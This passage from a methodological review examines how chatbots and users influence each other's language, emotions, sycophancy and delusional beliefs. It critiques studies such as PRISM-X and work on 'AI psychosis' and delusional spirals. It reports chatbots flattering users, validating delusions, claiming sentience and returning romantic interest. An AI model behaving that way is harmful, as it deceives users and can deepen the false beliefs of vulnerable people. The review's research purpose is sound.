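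This affects both of Blevins's comparisons. ChatGPT's score shrinks less than the users' score because it depends on how often users' messages, which are mostly short, contain a feature. This widens the gap between the two scores. The comparison with human pairs is even less reliable. ChatGPT users got about the same function-word score as DailyDialog speakers, even though the formula probably lowered the ChatGPT users' score more. ChatGPT users may therefore respond to ChatGPT more strongly than people respond to each other.

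Multiplying the scores back up isn't enough to correct for length, because length also affects them in other ways. A 271-token reply has more room to repeat a user's noun than an 18-token message has to repeat the chatbot's. And if almost every long reply contains a preposition anyway, a user's preposition can't make one much more likely. Consistent with this, ChatGPT and its users scored similarly on prepositions (0.022 and 0.018) but very differently on negations, which a long reply can easily omit.

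Research on social power had a similar problem. *Echoes of power* (2011) proposed that people coordinate their language more with powerful people than with powerless ones, and that powerful people coordinate less. In *Not that much power* (2018), Xu, Cole and Reitter tested this on two datasets and found that the effect of power vanished or reversed after they controlled for simple features such as utterance length.

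ChatGPT probably converges more than its users do, but how much more is uncertain. The noun scores suggest this, and the shrinking factor affects them less because any one noun is missing from most messages. The turn-replacement study also found strong convergence by comparing models with people in the same position. A fairer test would compare messages of similar length and report the contrast alongside the score. For Dana, even the contrast would be a rough estimate, because it would depend on the 5% of chatbot replies without an article, which are likely to be unusual ones such as "Sure!"

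### Real pairs and random pairs

Chen and colleagues avoided the present-or-absent problem by using rates. They took 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o from WildChat, each at least five rounds long, and calculated how often each message used ten types of function word. They then measured the cosine similarity between each user message and the reply just before it, and between the same user message and a random GPT-4o reply from a different conversation.

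The random pairing estimates how alike any user message and any GPT-4o reply would be. What the real pair has beyond that belongs to the particular conversation. Chen and colleagues fitted

similarity = β0 + β1 · real + β2 · round + β3 · (real × round) + conversation effect + error,

where "real" is 1 for a real pair and 0 for a random one. β1 is the average gap between real and random pairs, β2 shows whether the random baseline drifts, and β3 shows how much the gap grows with each round. They ran the model twice, once for users' messages and once for GPT-4o's replies.

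The gap was 0.068 for GPT-4o and 0.037 for users. Blevins reports the same figure, 0.068, for ChatGPT's function-word score, but on a different scale. GPT-4o did most of its adapting in its first reply, which it wrote after seeing a single message. That reply had a gap of 0.171, and the gap was stable from the second reply onwards. The users' gap grew by about 0.004 per round, from roughly 0.02 to 0.05 over ten rounds on the fitted line.

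The growth came from only two types of word, first-person singular pronouns ("I", "my") and second-person pronouns ("you", "your"). Chen and colleagues redrew the random partners with ten different seeds, and the users' growth was significant every time. But leaving out the first round halved the estimate and made it indistinguishable from zero. The average also doesn't describe individual users well, because similarity rose in 50.2% of conversations and fell in nearly all the rest.

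Chen finds that users' similarity to the chatbot grows, while Blevins finds that it doesn't. This may be because the two studies measure different things, as Blevins points out. Suppose that in every round Dana closes a tenth of the remaining distance between her style and the chatbot's. The distance shrinks from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73. Her similarity to the chatbot grows, but the strength of her response in each round stays at a tenth. The results could also differ because the samples cover different models and conversation lengths, or because Chen's effect is confined to pronouns. The model itself is a less likely reason, since 499 conversations with GPT-3.5 gave the same estimate of 0.004, although in that smaller sample the estimate could have been due to chance.

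Similarity between two messages doesn't show which writer adapted to the other, so the users' gap is hard to attribute. If a user always writes "maybe" and the chatbot picks it up in its first reply, the user's second message will resemble that reply even though the user hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues accept that much of the users' average gap may reflect GPT-4o's adaptation in this way. Their evidence that users adapted is that the users' gap widened while GPT-4o's stayed flat.

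Chen and colleagues' explanation of the growth in similarity is less convincing. They suggest that users say "I" less as a conversation goes on, which brings them closer to GPT-4o, which seldom says "I". People also said "I" less over the course of phone calls with strangers, so the decline seems to be part of settling into a conversation. The random replies also came from GPT-4o, so a drift towards its general style should have raised similarity to those too, but the random baseline was flat. The growth therefore seems to depend on something specific to each conversation. It was strongest in a leftover category that included casual chat, translation and role-play, and absent from conversations about coding. Users in the leftover category may have been adapting to the chatbot, or the two sides may have settled into an exchange in which both had reason to say "you".

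A comparison with random partners from other conversations can't separate these explanations, because the topic changes along with the partner. Shuffling the messages within a conversation, as in the film study, would at least keep the topic roughly constant.

The phone calls came from Switchboard, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers. Speakers were less similar to their own partner than to random speakers, by 0.031. One possible reason is that when one person tells a story, the other mostly says "uh-huh". Chen and colleagues warn against attributing the contrast with WildChat to the chatbot, because the average turn in the calls had 18 tokens and spoken language uses function words differently from writing. They call for a comparison with written conversations between people.

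Participants can also converge in meaning while their wording diverges. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference abstract from August 2026, covers 148,484 conversations with AI from mainland China and Hong Kong. Meaning converged in about 77% of cases, and language diverged in about 57%. The abstract describes the AI as leading the accommodation, which agrees with the other studies on who moves more.

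### Matching emotions

Tone can converge as well. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations with companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A vision model extracted the text with about 90% accuracy, and a classifier scored each message for eight emotions, including joy, anger and love. This gave each conversation two series of emotion scores, one for the user and one for the chatbot.

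Comparing the series message by message would miss a reaction that arrives late. Chu and colleagues therefore used *dynamic time warping*, which stretches either series to find the best match. If u_i is the user's score in message i, c_j is the chatbot's in message j, and d is the distance between them, the cost of matching the series up to that point is

D(i, j) = d(u_i, c_j) + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1).

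The last value of D is the smallest total distance of any match. If a user's anger scores are 0, 0.8, 0 and a chatbot's are 0, 0, 0.8, 0, the method matches the user's first message to both of the chatbot's first two. The peaks then line up, and the total distance is 0.

Real pairs had significantly lower costs than randomly paired series (t = 8.47). Chu and colleagues take this as evidence that chatbots and users adapt to each other. The method can't show that, because the cost would also be 0 if the chatbot had become angry first. The comparison with random pairs also doesn't rule out that real pairs match because both sides are in the same situation. Two sides of one argument would match better than one side of an argument and one side of a flirtation.

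Another of their tests couldn't have failed. They tested whether the average cosine similarity between the emotion scores of each user message and its reply, which was 0.46, was above zero. The classifier's scores are never negative, so the cosine can't be negative either. Random pairs would have been a better comparison here too.

The chatbots' immediate replies to users are more informative. The higher a user's message scored on an emotion, the higher the reply tended to score on the same emotion, with slopes from 0.07 for surprise to 0.33 for joy. For anger, the slope was 0.11, so a user score 0.5 higher went with a chatbot score about 0.06 higher. Overall, the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than users did, and more joy and optimism.

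Chu and colleagues also found that, for seven of the eight emotions, the user was usually the first to express the emotion strongly. But the median screenshot shows five turns, and screenshots seldom begin at the start of a relationship, so a user who seems to start an argument may be answering an earlier chatbot message that isn't shown. The sample also overrepresents extreme exchanges, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge, because people tend to post the ones they find funny or shocking.

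### Before the first reply

People may also adjust to a chatbot before it has written anything. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to human agents with customers' messages to chatbots, using private customer-service data. An LLM judge scored each message separately on a scale from 1 to 5. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness, 5.3% higher on grammar and 1.4% higher on variety of vocabulary. Scores for how informative, clear or emotional the messages were did not differ significantly.

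The study didn't assign customers at random, so those who reached a chatbot may have differed in other ways, or had simpler problems, than those who reached a person. The data are private, and Zhang and Yu published only relative differences, which makes their result hard to check. They also describe messages to chatbots as shorter, although length isn't one of the six qualities they scored.

They then trained a model to recognise what customers wanted. Training it on messages to human agents, plus terse and elaborate rewrites of those messages, made it 2.9% more accurate on real messages to chatbots. Training it only on the terse rewrites made it 2.6% less accurate. This suggests that people don't all write tersely to chatbots.

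This early adjustment is compatible with what Blevins found. Someone can be curt with a chatbot from the first message and still echo its function words about as much as they echo a friend's, because the directional score subtracts the person's usual rate of using a word with that partner. If Dana never writes "please" to the chatbot, her score for "please" is zero, even if she often uses it with other people.

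## Predicting each message from the other participant's last one

Dana's sixth message might be angry because the chatbot's last draft was stern, or because she was already angry in her fifth. Scores for how closely two messages match can't separate these explanations. Chu and colleagues came closer by predicting companion chatbots' emotions from the user's preceding message, but their regression didn't include the chatbot's own previous reply, and they didn't predict the user's emotions from the chatbot's messages. *Cross-lagged regression* predicts each participant's score from both participants' preceding scores.

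### One equation for each participant

Let U_t be the hostility of Dana's message in round t, and M_t the hostility of the chatbot's reply:

U_t = a + b·U_{t−1} + c·M_{t−1} + error

M_t = a′ + b′·M_{t−1} + c′·U_t + error

The coefficients b and b′ measure *self-influence*, how much a participant's message depends on their own previous one, while c and c′ measure *cross-influence*, how much it depends on the other participant's last message. Suppose a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. If Dana's last message scored 4 and the chatbot's reply scored 6, her predicted next score is 1 + 2 + 1.8 = 4.8. If the reply had scored 2, the prediction would be 3.6. So c is how much Dana's predicted score changes for each extra point of hostility in the reply, when her own previous message is the same.

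A single conversation has too few rounds to estimate these numbers, so researchers pool hundreds of conversations, often allowing each person a different starting level (a random intercept). The resulting averages may not describe Dana.

The subscripts in the two equations differ because the user writes first in each round. The messages run U_1, M_1, U_2, M_2, so the chatbot answers Dana's message of the same round, while Dana answers the chatbot's message of the round before. A researcher who put U_{t−1} in the chatbot's equation would be using a message that the chatbot had already answered. If the chatbot responds directly only to Dana's latest message, substituting her equation into the chatbot's gives

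M_t = constant + (b′ + c′c)·M_{t−1} + c′b·U_{t−1} + error.

With c′ = 0.5 and b = 0.2, Dana's cross-influence on the chatbot would appear to be 0.1 instead of 0.5. If c is positive too, the chatbot would appear to depend on its own past more than it does.

Even with the right subscripts, c and c′ may not be comparable. The chatbot replies within seconds to the text it has received, whereas Dana may phone her landlord before she answers. She may also react to only one sentence of a long reply, or her scores may vary much less than the chatbot's.

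Statisticians call it *Granger causality* when one participant's earlier messages improve predictions of the other's next message beyond what the other's own earlier messages allow. The economist Clive Granger proposed a test for it in 1969. The name is misleading because improved prediction doesn't prove causation. A falling barometer helps predict rain but doesn't cause it. Likewise, a subject that upsets Dana and makes the chatbot stern can produce a measured cross-influence even if neither reacts to the other's tone.

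### Happiness after chatting and after journaling

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) applied cross-lagged regression to conversations about emotional topics. The study had 334 people in the United States each hold three conversations of about five minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot prompted to be empathic and therapeutic. Another 193 people wrote journal entries, spending about a minute on each. The twelve topics ranged from gratitude to hurt feelings, and both groups had the same opening questions. Journal writers covered all twelve topics, while each person in the chat group discussed three chosen at random. After every conversation or entry, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

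People were happier after chatting than after journaling, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of the twelve topics. When the topics are ranked from happiest to unhappiest by how people felt after journaling, the advantage of chatting grew by about 1.4 points with each step down the ranking, or about 16 points from top to bottom.

The journal group is meant to separate the effect of chatting on reported happiness from the effect of thinking about the topic. The chat and journal groups seem to have started out alike, which supports this comparison. People in the chat group wrote their first message before they saw any text from the chatbot, and those messages resembled the journal entries in length and sentiment.

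However, Heffner and colleagues describe randomising the topics, not which people chatted and which wrote journals. The journal writers were younger (37 on average, against 45) and more often women (62% against 43%). The larger advantage on negative topics remained after adjustment for age, gender, education and depression. Timing is harder to adjust for, because journal writers gave their rating about a minute after starting to recall a painful event and chat participants gave theirs about five minutes after. Part of the gap could therefore come from the memory becoming less painful over those minutes. Heffner and colleagues also excluded 48 of the 382 people who began the chat condition, some because they hadn't finished all three conversations. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, the remaining sample would look happier than the full group would have.

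The journal group can't show who influenced whom from turn to turn, because journal writers wrote only one entry per topic. On negative topics, participants' messages to the chatbot became more positive by 0.94 points per round on a scale from 0 to 10. On positive topics, they became less positive by 0.37 points per round. The chatbot's cheerfulness may have lifted people's mood on the negative topics. But messages that start out very gloomy or very happy have little room to become more so, and they could drift back towards an ordinary tone without any help from the chatbot. Having journal writers write four entries in a row on the same topic would have shown how much of the change happens without replies.

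For the cross-lagged regression, GPT-4 scored the sentiment of each message blind. Conversations averaged just under four rounds. Self-influence was 0.21 for users and 0.18 for the chatbot, and cross-influence was 0.35 in both directions. So if a chatbot message was one point more positive, the regression predicted that the user's next message would be 0.35 points more positive, given the same previous message from the user.

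Heffner and colleagues describe the predictors in both equations as scores at time t−1 but don't say whether t counts rounds. If t counts rounds, the 0.35 for the chatbot is the diluted coefficient c′b from the derivation above. With b at 0.21, the real c′ would have to be about 1.7, which would mean the chatbot exaggerated every change in the user's tone. Heffner and colleagues more likely paired each reply with the message it answered.

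Although the cross-influence was equal, the chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases. A chatbot's sentiment can rise and fall with the user's and still stay well above it. Across whole conversations, the chatbot's average sentiment was roughly 3.90 + 0.59 times the user's, so a user who averaged 2 would typically face a chatbot averaging about 5.1.

Heffner and colleagues also conclude that the chatbot had more influence on people during negative topics. They divide the explained variation in users' sentiment between the chatbot and the user's own past, and the chatbot's share rose from 46% on positive topics to 69% on negative ones. But the chatbot's share can also rise because the user's own past explains less. If the chatbot accounts for 2 units of variation and the user's past for 3, the chatbot's share is 40%. If the user's part falls to 1 unit, the chatbot's share becomes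 67%, although its contribution hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened here. Users' self-influence fell by about 0.03 with each step towards the more negative topics, but Heffner and colleagues report no corresponding change in the chatbot's cross-influence on users. It is safer to conclude that people's sentiment depended less on their own previous message when the topic was negative.

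A separate model linked the messages to the happiness ratings using *sentiment prediction errors*, the gaps between how positive a message was and how positive it was expected to be. The expected score is a neutral 5 for a person's first message and the score of that first message for all later ones. Someone who starts at 2 and ends at 6 has a first error of −3 and a last error of +4. Both errors predicted happiness after the conversation, the first more strongly. The model also predicted journal writers' average happiness fairly well (a correlation of 0.47) from the sentiment of their writing alone. Nobody asked participants what they expected to feel, so the expected scores are a modelling assumption.

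### Sycophancy and relationship seeking in PRISM-X

Sentiment is a broad trait, and when a chatbot cheers someone up, that is often what the person wants. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied two traits that cause more concern. The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. They used the old ratings to fine-tune two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a separate representation of each person's preferences. The study's other two models were the unmodified Llama and a Llama model whose prompt contained information about the participant.

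Every participant talked to all four models, so the fine-tuned models had the same users as the others. The conversations took place side by side on one screen, with the models' identities hidden and their positions randomised. Participants did this four times, once each on an open topic, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing.

An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, scored messages from 1 to 10 for sycophancy and relationship seeking. For a model, sycophancy meant excessive agreement, undeserved flattery and avoiding disagreement. For a user, it meant excessive agreement with the assistant and praise for it. Relationship seeking meant acting as a social companion (for a model) or treating the assistant as one (for a user). The judge gave very similar scores in repeated runs, but this doesn't show that people would agree with them. When it scored individual messages, its input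 also included the conversation up to that point, so some of the cross-influence may come from earlier messages affecting the scores.

The regressions cover the two fine-tuned models, in conversations with at least three user messages. That left 486 participants and 6,784 rounds. Kirk and colleagues' main text describes both predictors as coming from the previous turn, but the equations in their appendix correctly pair each reply with the user's message of the same round. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The coefficients were:

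| Predicted score | Predictor | Sycophancy, real users | Sycophancy, simulated users | Relationship seeking, real users | Relationship seeking, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | User's previous message | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| User's message | Model's previous reply | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.02* |
| Model's reply | Model's previous reply | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
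| Model's reply | User's message, same round | 0.15 | −0.08 | 0.14 | −0.08 |

*Not distinguishable from zero.

Among real users, all the cross-influences are positive, and Kirk and colleagues call sycophancy mutually reinforcing, but the reinforcement is weak. A user message one point more sycophantic predicts a reply 0.151 points more sycophantic, which predicts an increase of 0.057 × 0.151, or less than 0.01 points, in the user's next message. At that strength, a burst of flattery would fade quickly. The regression also had little variation in sycophancy to estimate from, since 90% of real users' conversations got the lowest possible score.

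The same people talked to all four models, which allows a check that doesn't depend on the regression. The fine-tuned models scored half a point higher on sycophancy than the other two, but users' own sycophancy and relationship seeking did not differ significantly between models. This is further evidence that any effect within such short conversations is small. It is consistent with the regression, which would predict an increase in users' sycophancy of only about 0.03 points (0.057 × 0.5). However, participants ran the four conversations at once, so a remark to one model may have reflected what another had just written, which would make users' behavior differ less between models.

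The sycophancy results also show why comparing the two directions is risky. The user's influence on the model looks more than twice as large as the reverse, 0.151 against 0.057. But the variances that Kirk and colleagues published imply that users' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7 and models' scores about 1.3, so a one-point change is more unusual for a user than for a model. Expressed in standard deviations, the order reverses: the user's influence on the model is about 0.08, and the model's influence on the user is about 0.10. For relationship seeking, the two standard deviations are almost equal, so the user's influence remains about twice as large.

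### What simulated users got wrong

Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, self-description and stated preferences for AI behaviour. They also gave it the same topic instructions as the participant and told it to be casual and brief. The judge still rated its messages far less natural than people's (2.3 against 7.3 on average). The simulated users were also more sycophantic (3.4 against 1.2), sought more of a relationship (4.4 against 2.2) and disclosed more about themselves (3.9 against 2.5). They tended towards general policy questions such as universal basic income, while real users also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news.

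In the regressions, when a user became more sycophantic, the model's reply tended to become more sycophantic if the user was real, but slightly less sycophantic if the user was simulated. With only simulated users, researchers would have concluded that the models dampen sycophancy.

It isn't clear why the sign changed. Models may respond differently to the polished style of simulated users, or to the subjects they choose. The relationship may also be curved. Real users mostly scored 1, while simulated users averaged above 3. If models return mild flattery but flatter less when the user's flattery is heavy, a line fitted to the low scores would slope up and one fitted to the higher scores would slope down. In that case, models would treat a real user who flattered them heavily just as they treated GPT-4o, but simulated conversations would still be a poor guide to ordinary use, where such users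 are rare.

Simulated users reproduced the models' influence on real users for sycophancy but not for relationship seeking. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.06 with both kinds of user. For relationship seeking, it was 0.07 with real users but indistinguishable from zero with simulated ones, which mostly stayed at their own high level whatever the model wrote. Tests that rely on such a simulator could therefore miss a real effect on people, and human data are needed to know which coefficients to trust.

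Simulated users did better at ranking models overall. Taken together, they ranked the four models in the same order as real users did. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were playing in only 32% of trials, when guessing would give 25%. People's own ratings matched their top-ranked choice 69% of the time. The simulated users were also heavily biased by position, ranking the model they saw first as the best in 45% of trials and the one they saw last in 7%. So a developer might use simulated users to compare models on average, if the order is random, but not to study how one person and one model affect each other.

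The persona drift that Lu and colleagues found after emotional disclosures came entirely from conversations with simulated users. If those users disclosed as freely as GPT-4o did in PRISM-X, the drift in therapy-like conversations may be larger than real users would produce. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with three different simulators, but all three could disclose more than real users do.

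GPT-4o with a written persona is also an old and simple simulator. Kirk and colleagues point to newer ones trained on human behaviour, and recommend calibrating simulated users to how real people write. For studies of influence, a simulator would need to reproduce the cross-influences found with real users, including their signs, as well as people's average sycophancy or message length.

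## Influence that builds up and fades in delusional conversations

Cross-lagged regression can represent a lasting effect only by passing it along from one message to the next. That may be enough for a five-minute chat about gratitude, but some people talk to a chatbot for months and come to believe they have worked out faster-than-light travel, or that the chatbot is conscious. News reports call these cases "AI psychosis". Researchers disagree about how much the chatbot contributes to them, and the answer depends partly on whether small influences add up.

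### A feedback loop, or a course the user was already on

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that the user and the chatbot strengthen a false belief together, a process they call *bidirectional belief amplification*. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his colleagues are plotting against him, as he suspects. Training on people's ratings tends to reward agreement, so the chatbot may validate his suspicion. He takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and writes back with more conviction. The chatbot responds to the whole transcript, which now includes that message, so its next reply goes further too. He may also start to see the chatbot as a friend, which makes him less likely to doubt it. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated or who have a condition that affects how they weigh evidence.

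*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a person with psychosis passing a delusion to someone close. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot is not psychotic, and that nobody knows the diagnoses of most people in the reported cases. This is mainly an objection to the name. Dohnány and colleagues use a chatbot's "belief" to mean only its capacity to play a character who holds that belief, and the loop requires only that each side's text changes the other's.

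Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is thin. Two of them have seen similar cases in UK mental health clinics. They also simulated 300 conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both a user with some degree of paranoia and a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. The simulated user wondered whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. In lagged regressions, the coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot. This shows that GPT-4o-mini can amplify paranoia when it talks to itself. But in PRISM-X, simulated users reversed the sign of one influence found with real people, so we can infer little from the 0.374 about how a person would respond.

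Alternatively, the user's delusions might have developed the same way anyway. People have long incorporated radio and television into their delusions, for example by believing that a presenter is talking about them, but the broadcasts didn't necessarily cause the delusions. A chatbot's agreement with a delusion may also make no difference, even though it makes the chatbot look more responsible than a television. Contradicting a delusion is known to be a poor treatment for it, so a chatbot that disagreed might have left the user just as convinced.

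A transcript full of agreement fits both accounts. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to see how the same person would have behaved at the same time with a different chatbot. No chat log contains that comparison, and simulations such as the one in *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) can only imitate the person.

### The chat logs of nineteen people

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested the two accounts on real conversations. Nineteen people donated chat logs containing 390,447 messages. Some came from The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and others through media contacts. Ten had mostly used GPT-4o and one had mostly used GPT-5. The researchers couldn't tell which model the other eight had used.

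*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes these logs, which span 4,761 conversations. Nine of the nineteen logs contained pseudoscientific theories, and nine contained discussions of AI sentience that were a possible symptom. Six people performed rituals, four felt that they had supernatural powers and three felt watched. All nineteen users at some point wrote as if the chatbot were sentient, and in all but one log the chatbot claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages.

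Moore and colleagues also counted what followed particular kinds of message. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to bring it up. Similarly, a chatbot that returns a user's affection may be responding to that message, or continuing a romantic role-play that began an hour earlier. To distinguish these explanations, an analysis has to account for what each side had already written.

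### Labelling a delusion

For that analysis, Mehta and colleagues used a language model to label each message by whether or not it endorsed a delusion. A delusion here means an impossible or extremely implausible idea put forward as a real belief, not as a joke, a hypothesis or a story. The label describes the text and is not a diagnosis.

Compared with the majority view of three human raters, the model's labels for users' messages had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80. According to the raters, a third of the messages the model flagged were not delusional, and the model missed a fifth of the messages that were delusional. For chatbots' messages, precision was 0.75 and recall 0.82. The raters agreed with each other only moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.53 for users' messages and 0.60 for chatbots').

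Even these figures may be too favourable. Moore and colleagues describe checking each label on just 20 messages, ten that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. Mehta and colleagues' figures for users match what such a check would give if the model had also flagged two of the random messages, and the raters agreed with 8 of the 12 flags and found 2 delusions that the model had missed. If the figures come from that check, the recall is probably too high, because any missed delusions are among the unflagged messages, which make up most of the logs but less than half of the check.

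The scoring wasn't blind either. The labelling model's input included the three messages before the one being labelled, so a chatbot's delusional reply could affect the label given to the user's next message.

### An influence that decays with each turn

Mehta and colleagues distinguish four pathways by which delusional messages can make later messages more likely to be delusional. A user's messages can affect the chatbot's (*mirroring*), and the chatbot's can affect the user's (*reinforcement*). A user's messages can also affect their own later ones (*entrenchment*), because people tend to stick to beliefs they have stated. A chatbot's messages can affect its own later ones too (*self-consistency*), because training a model to continue text plausibly discourages it from contradicting what it has already written.

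Each pathway has a hidden quantity, z, which stands for the influence that has built up along it so far. With U for the user and M for the chatbot, the model is

log-odds(U_t endorses a delusion) = a_U + β_MU · z_MU,t + β_UU · z_UU,t

log-odds(M_t endorses a delusion) = a_M + β_UM · z_UM,t + β_MM · z_MM,t

where the first letter of each pair is the source of the influence and the second is its target. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability. Along every pathway, z changes by the same rule:

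z_t = e^(−λ) · (z_{t−1} + u_t)

Here u_t is the number of delusional messages from the source since the target's last message, and λ sets how fast the influence decays. Each time the target writes a message, z shrinks by the factor e^(−λ). z resets to zero when a new conversation starts. Each participant has their own a and β, but all participants share one λ for each pathway.

For the chatbot's influence on the user, Mehta and colleagues estimate an average β of 1.25 and a λ of 0.86, so the factor is 0.42. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion for the first time in a conversation. At the user's next message, z is 0.42, which adds 1.25 × 0.42 = 0.53 to the log-odds. This would raise a user's chance of endorsing a delusion from 10% to about 16%. If the next reply endorses a delusion too, z becomes 0.42 × (0.42 + 1) = 0.60. After a long run of such replies, z levels off at 0.73, which would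 raise the same 10% chance to about 22%. The influence fades fast enough that a long run of delusional replies has less than twice the effect of one.

### Which influence is larger depends on when it is measured

To compare the two accounts, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the chatbot's influence on the user. The full model fitted better, and by more than chance would explain. The test statistic was 2988.49, compared with an expected value of around 3 if the chatbot's messages had added nothing. The statistic is so large mainly because there were 390,447 messages, and the improvement for a typical message was small. If about half of the messages came from users, the full model gave the actual label of a user's message less than 1% more probability on average.

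The user's influence on the chatbot had a coefficient of 5.68, against 1.25 in the other direction. The difference in practice is smaller than these numbers suggest, because the influence decays once before it first has an effect. The user's influence decays faster, with a half-life of 0.46 of the chatbot's turns (λ = 1.51), compared with 0.81 of the user's turns for the chatbot's influence. A single delusional message therefore adds the following to the other participant's log-odds:

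| Turns by the other participant since the message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum over all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's influence on the chatbot | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.61 |
| Chatbot's influence on the user | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The two are equal when

5.68 · e^(−1.51k) = 1.25 · e^(−0.86k), so k = ln(5.68/1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3 turns.

From the third turn on, the chatbot's influence is larger than the user's. Mehta and colleagues describe people's influence on chatbots as strong but short-lived and chatbots' influence on people as longer-lasting. That is correct, but both effects are small by the third turn. A delusional chatbot message then raises the odds of a delusional user message by about 10%, and a delusional user message raises the odds of a delusional reply by about 6%. Added up over all later turns, one delusional message from a user still has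 more direct effect than one from a chatbot.

Mehta and colleagues also calculated how much influence had built up along each pathway at a typical message, by averaging β·z over the conversations:

| Pathway | Half-life, in turns | Average influence (log-odds) | 95% interval | Share of messages with influence above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.48 | 3.2% |
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.8% |
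| User to self | about 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.24 to 0.63 | 2.8% |
| Chatbot to self | about 2.5 | 1.09 | 0.77 to 1.40 | 25.8% |

On this measure, the chatbot influences the user more than the user influences the chatbot, although the intervals overlap. This seems to be because the chatbots endorsed delusions more often, since each of their delusional messages had a smaller total effect than a user's. Moore and colleagues found that users endorsed delusions in 15.5% of their messages. Multiplying that by the total effect of 1.61 per message in the earlier table gives 0.25, close to the reported average of 0.24. For the chatbot, an average of 0.38 and a total effect of 0.92 per message imply about 41 delusional replies for every 100 user messages. This estimate is rough because it ignores differences between people and the return to zero in each new conversation. A chatbot that endorsed delusions less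 often would therefore have less influence on this measure, even if people reacted to each endorsement the same way.

The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest. An average of 1.09 means that its own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion. In a quarter of its messages, they raised the odds more than sevenfold. The half-life of 2.5 turns also lets this influence build up much more, so a long run of delusional messages has about four times the effect of one. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. They point out that in their model, a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages matters more than its agreement with the user, whereas public discussion has mostly blamed sycophancy.

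### A subject that persists can look like influence

The full model's better fit is evidence of Granger causality, but Mehta and colleagues make clear that this does not prove causation. A conversation topic that affects both the person and the AI can produce the same result.

A chatbot's reply can be a very good predictor of a user's next message even when neither influences the other. For example, a man might talk to a chatbot about his theory of physics and his shopping, spending half his messages on each. On physics, 60% of his messages and 80% of the chatbot's endorse a delusion, regardless of what the other has just written, while none do on shopping. Say his last message didn't endorse a delusion and the subject stays the same. If the chatbot's reply endorses one, they must be talking about physics, so there is a 60% chance that his next message will too. If the reply doesn't, they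 are probably talking about shopping, and the chance is about 4%.

Mehta and colleagues' model would do better than this because it uses all of the man's earlier messages, which together reveal the subject more reliably than one message does. But they don't reveal it completely, especially when many of the labels are wrong. If the labelling model misses a delusion in the man's message but detects it in the chatbot's reply, the reply will seem to predict what the man's own message should have predicted.

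The same problem affects estimates of each participant's influence on themselves, probably more strongly. The model gives each participant a separate starting level, but it doesn't do this for each conversation. Someone may have hundreds of conversations, some about recipes and some about whether the chatbot has a soul. In the second kind, delusional messages follow one another because of the topic. The model has no other way to represent this, so it treats this pattern as an effect of the participants' earlier messages.

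A user's first request can have a similar effect. Suppose someone opens a conversation by asking a chatbot to speak as an awakened being, and it gives fifty delusional replies in that role. The request stays in the transcript and may shape all fifty. But the model requires the user's influence to fade by half in less than one turn, so it has to attribute the later replies to the chatbot itself, whose previous reply was also delusional. Mehta and colleagues report that some conversations seemed to begin as role-play or fiction before turning into real belief.

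The chatbot probably does influence itself to some extent, because the transcript includes its own earlier replies. But it is unclear how much of the 1.09 comes from those replies and how much from everything else that stays the same during a conversation. Giving each conversation its own starting level would be a useful check, but it might also absorb some real influence, because a loop that runs for a whole conversation raises that conversation's level.

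### What the labels leave out

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their labels record what a message contains, not what anyone believes. This affects the comparison between people and chatbots because they write so differently. A man who is certain he has discovered a new law of physics may write "ok, what about the third equation?", which endorses nothing. The chatbot answers at length and often begins by restating his idea, and each restatement can count as another endorsement. Moore and colleagues found that 36.3% of chatbot messages summarized what the user had written. Part of the chatbot's greater persistence may therefore be repetition, while the man's belief persists without appearing in his messages.

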